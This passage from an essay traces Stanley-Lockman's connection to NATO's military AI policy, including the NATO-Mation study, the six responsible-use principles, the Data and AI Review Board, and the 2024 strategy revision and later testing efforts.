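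In February 2026 the department counted 378 uses of AI. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing responsible use had filled three of its ten posts. Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that, according to officials, projects don't always closely follow the department's guidelines. The Pentagon's experience supports Stanley-Lockman's earlier claim that implementation would depend more on oversight structures than on principles or tools.

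Washington therefore no longer leads in the sense Stanley-Lockman meant, which included bringing allies along. Kliman finds that American and European views on targeting and autonomous operations have diverged, and warns that interoperable systems will be hard to field without at least a baseline standard for specific uses. The divergence Stanley-Lockman feared in 2021 now exists, and much of it concerns the subject she left out. She had planned for allies who lagged behind the United States or went their own way but, as in her 2015 brief on the third offset strategy, gave little thought to Washington itself moving away.

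Kliman advises both sides to begin with AI uses further from combat, such as logistics, cyber defence and processing intelligence data. Stanley-Lockman studied a similar list. Her test agreements would suit this work, since a laboratory can pay for time on an ally's range without either government endorsing a declaration.

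## NATO's AI policy and her part in it

Stanley-Lockman first contributed to NATO's thinking on AI from outside, when she co-wrote *NATO-Mation* for the NATO Defense College. The study appeared in December 2020, ten months before the alliance had an AI strategy.

### The "NATO-Mation" study

The project began with Andrea Gilli, who wrote a short brief alone. *Preparing for "NATO-mation"* (2019) reported a common fear that AI would spread military capabilities quickly and raise the risk of conflict. Mauro Gilli, Ann-Sophie Leonard and Stanley-Lockman joined him for the longer study. The NATO Defense College's announcement names Andrea Gilli as the author "with" the other three, and its *NDC Research Paper* listing names only him. Neither describes how the four divided the work, so it is impossible to credit Stanley-Lockman with any particular proposal.

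Gilli and colleagues proposed a "3S" strategy, which General Lanata equated in his foreword with his command's motto of starting small, thinking big and scaling up. A headquarters would begin with a commercial product that already works, use it to show some value, and then extend it. Gilli and colleagues also wanted NATO to protect and nurture its innovators, and Lanata pointed to a new Innovation Branch at his command as an example. Its laboratory was trying out AI on open-source data to help intelligence staff assess the risks in a target area. He thought the technology itself was the easier part, because commercial software can be out of date before a defence ministry has finished buying it.

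Berger (2021), in *The Alliance in the loop*, lists five priorities from "NATO-mation", without specifying whether he means the 2019 brief or the 2020 study:

- ethical principles for developing AI
- a more innovative workforce
- new concepts and doctrine, tested in exercises and wargames
- more research spending to keep a technological lead
- arms control

In 2021, Stanley-Lockman included ethics and arms control in her definition of responsible military AI. Gilli had raised the spread of AI and the danger of escalation before she joined him, so the overlap between their ideas is weak evidence of who influenced whom.

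Lanata warned that ethical reflection must not slow NATO down in exploring the technology or in research and development. He expected the alliance to discover the ethical issues as it went along. Eight months later, Stanley-Lockman argued that allies should align their ethical frameworks early. The two views are compatible in laboratory work, since researchers often can't tell what problems a system will raise until they have built it. They conflict when a government has to pay, because if a ministry wants the ethical risks settled before it invests, putting off the ethical work delays the purchase.

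### What is known of her NATO posts

She later worked on innovation and AI policy at NATO, but no NATO page, author note or event programme found so far confirms her title, unit or dates. Her current post is also unconfirmed. PRIO's biography of her predates her move to NATO.

Two units of NATO's civilian staff are the most likely places for such work, and her subjects fit either one. According to the Martens Centre (2022), a Brussels think tank, NATO created an Innovation Unit and a Data Policy Unit in its Emerging Security Challenges Division in 2019. The Innovation Unit worked on getting technology adopted faster, and the Data Policy Unit worked on how to treat data as a strategic resource.

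She may also have co-written "An Artificial Intelligence Strategy for NATO", published in the alliance's magazine *NATO Review* in October 2021, and a chapter on NATO in the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. Their authorship is unconfirmed, so neither can serve as evidence of her views.

NATO does not name the drafters of its AI policy, and no source credits her with any part of it. Where the policy resembles her earlier writing, she may have influenced it, or she and the drafters may have drawn on the same debate.

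### The six principles

NATO published a summary of its first AI strategy when defence ministers agreed it in October 2021. This was unusual for an organisation that tries "to keep secrets a lot", as David van Weel, then its assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, put it. He hoped openness would "bridge a gap of distrust" in the technology, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He thought Western armed forces were late to AI and took a risk by adopting products made for commercial customers.

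With this strategy, the allies aim to set an example of responsible use, adopt AI faster, protect their own AI, and guard against malicious use of AI by others. The strategy's Principles of Responsible Use cover every type of application, from personnel software to the controls of an unmanned vehicle. Most of the principles closely match one of the Pentagon's five from 2020, and *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes the two approaches as relatively similar.

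| NATO principle | What the allies committed to | Nearest Pentagon principle |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Obey national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law "as applicable" | None |
| Responsibility and accountability | Use appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility | Responsible |
| Explainability and traceability | Make systems appropriately understandable, transparent and open to review | Traceable |
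| Reliability | Define each use explicitly, and test safety, security and robustness throughout the system's life | Reliable |
| Governability | Let people detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that misbehaves | Governable |
| Bias mitigation | Take active steps to minimise unintended bias in systems and data | Equitable |

Some of the wording makes agreement easier, because thirty governments could sign the text without changing much of what they already did. NATO's members have not all joined the same treaties, and "as applicable" lets each keep to its own obligations. Three of the six principles contain "appropriate" or "appropriately", which leaves open how much judgement, explanation or human involvement is enough.

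NATO presents the principles as a baseline that makes its members' policies consistent enough for interoperability. Countries with their own principles keep them. Stanley-Lockman had given the same reason for common rules two months earlier, but General Mercier had also given it in 2018. NATO also committed to assessing risks or impacts before deploying AI, and planned test centres to develop good practice for the allies.

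### The review board

A year later, on 13 October 2022, defence ministers agreed to set up the Data and AI Review Board to help turn the principles into practice. Each member country nominates one person, who can come from government, a university, a company or civil society and work in any field from computer science to philosophy. The board's first task was to develop a "user-friendly" certification standard for responsible AI. NATO was piloting AI in cyber defence, climate change and imagery analysis at the time, according to its announcement of the board.

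This was to be a process standard, which covers how a team worked, for example whether it recorded the source of its data, tested the system and named the people responsible. A product standard might instead set a maximum error rate for software that recognises vehicles. A process standard suits an alliance that uses AI for many unrelated jobs, because no single error rate would make sense for all of them, but a team can follow every step and still build a poor system.

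The standard would apply to what NATO calls its Enterprise, meaning its own headquarters, commands and agencies. These bodies must comply with the standard once it exists, and people in charge of their AI projects periodically assess their own work against the six principles. National armed forces may use the board's tools if they wish. They own most of the alliance's weapons, so the strongest obligations don't cover most of those weapons. The public summary of the board's role mentions no power to stop a project and no outside auditor. It requires the board to avoid "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly, which is close to what Lanata had asked for.

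The board first met in February 2023 and began developing the standard. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology*, an overview updated on 30 November 2026, lists that meeting but no finished standard. NATO may have finished one without announcing it. If not, its project teams have spent nearly four years judging their own work without the standard that ministers promised them.

### From a principle to a check

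The strategy's traceability principle says that AI must be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and that NATO or national authorities must have ways to verify and validate it. Nobody can test software for "transparency" directly, so to turn the principle into a working rule, someone has to decide what records the software must keep and what a reviewer should be able to learn from them.

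*Context is Everything* (Meerveld and Lindelauf, 2025) compares satellites with underwater vehicles to show that the answer depends on the system. Satellites follow predictable orbits, and operators usually have hours or days to avoid a collision, so they have time for a detailed audit before and after the decision.

If a NATO agency used software that recommends when to move a satellite, the project's owner would first explain in the self-assessment how a reviewer could reconstruct a recommendation. The software would then have to save the tracking data it received, the program version, the estimated chance of a collision and the operator's decision. Later, a reviewer would run the same data through the same version. The system would fail the check if it produced a different recommendation or if the record did not show who had approved the manoeuvre, even if the satellite had come through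 safely.

An underwater vehicle that hunts for mines may have to identify an object in real time, using signals distorted by currents, salinity and the noise of ships and marine life. A complete log will help investigators afterwards, but it won't help the operator decide what to do. Meerveld and Lindelauf therefore recommend that such systems report a confidence level and have a fail-safe. A reviewer can also test the confidence figures. Out of 100 objects that the software rates 90% likely to be mines, about 90 should turn out to be mines. If only 60 do, the figures are giving the operator false assurance.

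Both checks come from the same sentence in the strategy, and an engineer could not have derived either from that sentence alone.

### Are the principles too general?

Meerveld and Lindelauf think existing frameworks too often treat such principles as applying the same way everywhere. They argue that without clear guidance, soldiers and data scientists apply the principles inconsistently, which reduces trust in the systems and can damage the alliance's moral authority. They propose sorting military activity into 75 contexts by combining five domains (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace), five types of operation and three levels of conflict.

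Responsibility, for example, differs between combat and cyber defence. In high-intensity combat, they write, ethical and legal standards require full human control over weapons. But a software agent defending an electricity grid against hackers often acts too fast for a person to approve each step. Responsibility then lies mostly with the people who design the agent, set its limits and check that its behaviour stays predictable and traceable.

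Meerveld and Lindelauf's diagnosis is better than their remedy, because applying six principles in 75 contexts would require 450 interpretations, which few project teams would read. They acknowledge that real missions cross the boundaries between contexts, and they suggest grouping contexts where necessary. A process standard could achieve much of the same with less documentation, because all project teams would answer the same questions but could give different answers. The strategy's drafters also meant the principles to be general, as a foundation for more detailed practices. That was a good defence in 2021, but it gets weaker each year that passes without the certification standard.

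Simona Soare of Lancaster University pointed out in Defence and Security Systems International, a trade magazine, that the principles are voluntary and that NATO has no mechanism to enforce them. She added that even a willing government has "no formula" for putting explainability into practice.

Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI policy, replied in the same article that the allies would close the gap through continuing review and dialogue. NATO had also developed a toolkit for putting the policy into practice, and planned to try it on major uses and adapt it. He denied that principles deprived the alliance of a military advantage, and compared them to seatbelts rather than brakes.

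Loutas's seatbelt comparison works for an officer who would otherwise refuse to use a system they can't understand. His colleague Nguyen (2024), in *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, similarly listed AI's "black box" character among the main challenges because it affects the trust of commanders, users and the public. But some safeguards do act as brakes. A test that finds a dangerous fault should delay the system, and a policy that never delayed anything would be hard to take seriously.

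Soare also saw a practical reason for compliance, because soldiers will not use software they don't trust. This probably holds for a tool that fails often and visibly. That reluctance offers less protection against a tool that is usually right, since users may stop checking it. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, warns that military AI creates more room for human error and miscalculation.

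*Navigating the AI frontier*, a peer-reviewed article on the war in Ukraine, argues that strict regulation of military AI is unlikely, especially through formal organisations such as NATO. One reason it gives is that the line between civilian and military technology is blurred. NATO also works by consensus, so a binding rule would need the agreement of every member government, including Washington.

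### The 2024 revision and what came after

At the Washington summit in July 2024, NATO's leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy, mainly because of generative AI, which produces text, code, images and audio. The alliance wanted to use it "as soon as possible" where applicable. The strategy also covers new concerns, including a possible shortage of good public data for training models, the energy that large models consume, and disinformation that could affect elections.

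The six principles stayed the same, although general-purpose models fit the reliability principle badly. It requires "explicit, well-defined use cases", and people value general-purpose models largely because they can use them for jobs that nobody defined in advance. An assistant called AIDA, which NATO Allied Command Transformation is developing, shows the difficulty. The command plans for AIDA to draft documents and answer queries about data, and eventually to give each staff officer a team of AI agents that do research, write briefings and coordinate feedback. If a wrong figure reached a general's briefing through these agents, a reviewer would have to find out which agent introduced it and whether a person had checked it.

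The revision went further than the first strategy on testing. NATO now wanted the elements of an alliance-wide system of TEVV, using test centres affiliated with its Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), an agency that helps start-ups develop technology for defence. DIANA had doubled its network in March 2024, to 182 test centres in 28 countries. The allies also agreed to add measurable steps on AI to the process by which NATO plans its members' forces. These steps could have more effect than the principles, because governments already answer to one another in that process for what they have promised to provide.

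Since then NATO has concentrated on speed. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) cites news from April 2025 that NATO had bought an "AI-enabled warfighting system". Two and a half years earlier, the uses of AI that NATO mentioned were cyber defence, climate change and imagery. At the Hague summit in June 2025, leaders endorsed a plan to bring new technological products into their armed forces within 24 months. The plan calls for governments to accept more risk and provides for NATO approval standards meant to build trust in new products. NATO's overview does not specify whether those standards will include the six principles, but it still describes the review board as the focal point for responsible AI.

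Leaders added measures on production at the Ankara summit in July 2026. They promised more than $40 billion over five years for defence against drones, including a marketplace for NATO-tested counter-drone systems.

In March 2026 a NATO test range in Latvia held its first TEVV campaign for uncrewed systems. This resembles the shared testing that Stanley-Lockman recommended in her *Toolbox*, although NATO does not attribute the idea to her, and its 2021 strategy already provided for test centres. Such trials are good for checking reliability but much less useful for judging whether a use is lawful or who is responsible for it. NATO has not made clear which allies can see the results, and she had identified reluctance to share test data as the main obstacle to joint testing.
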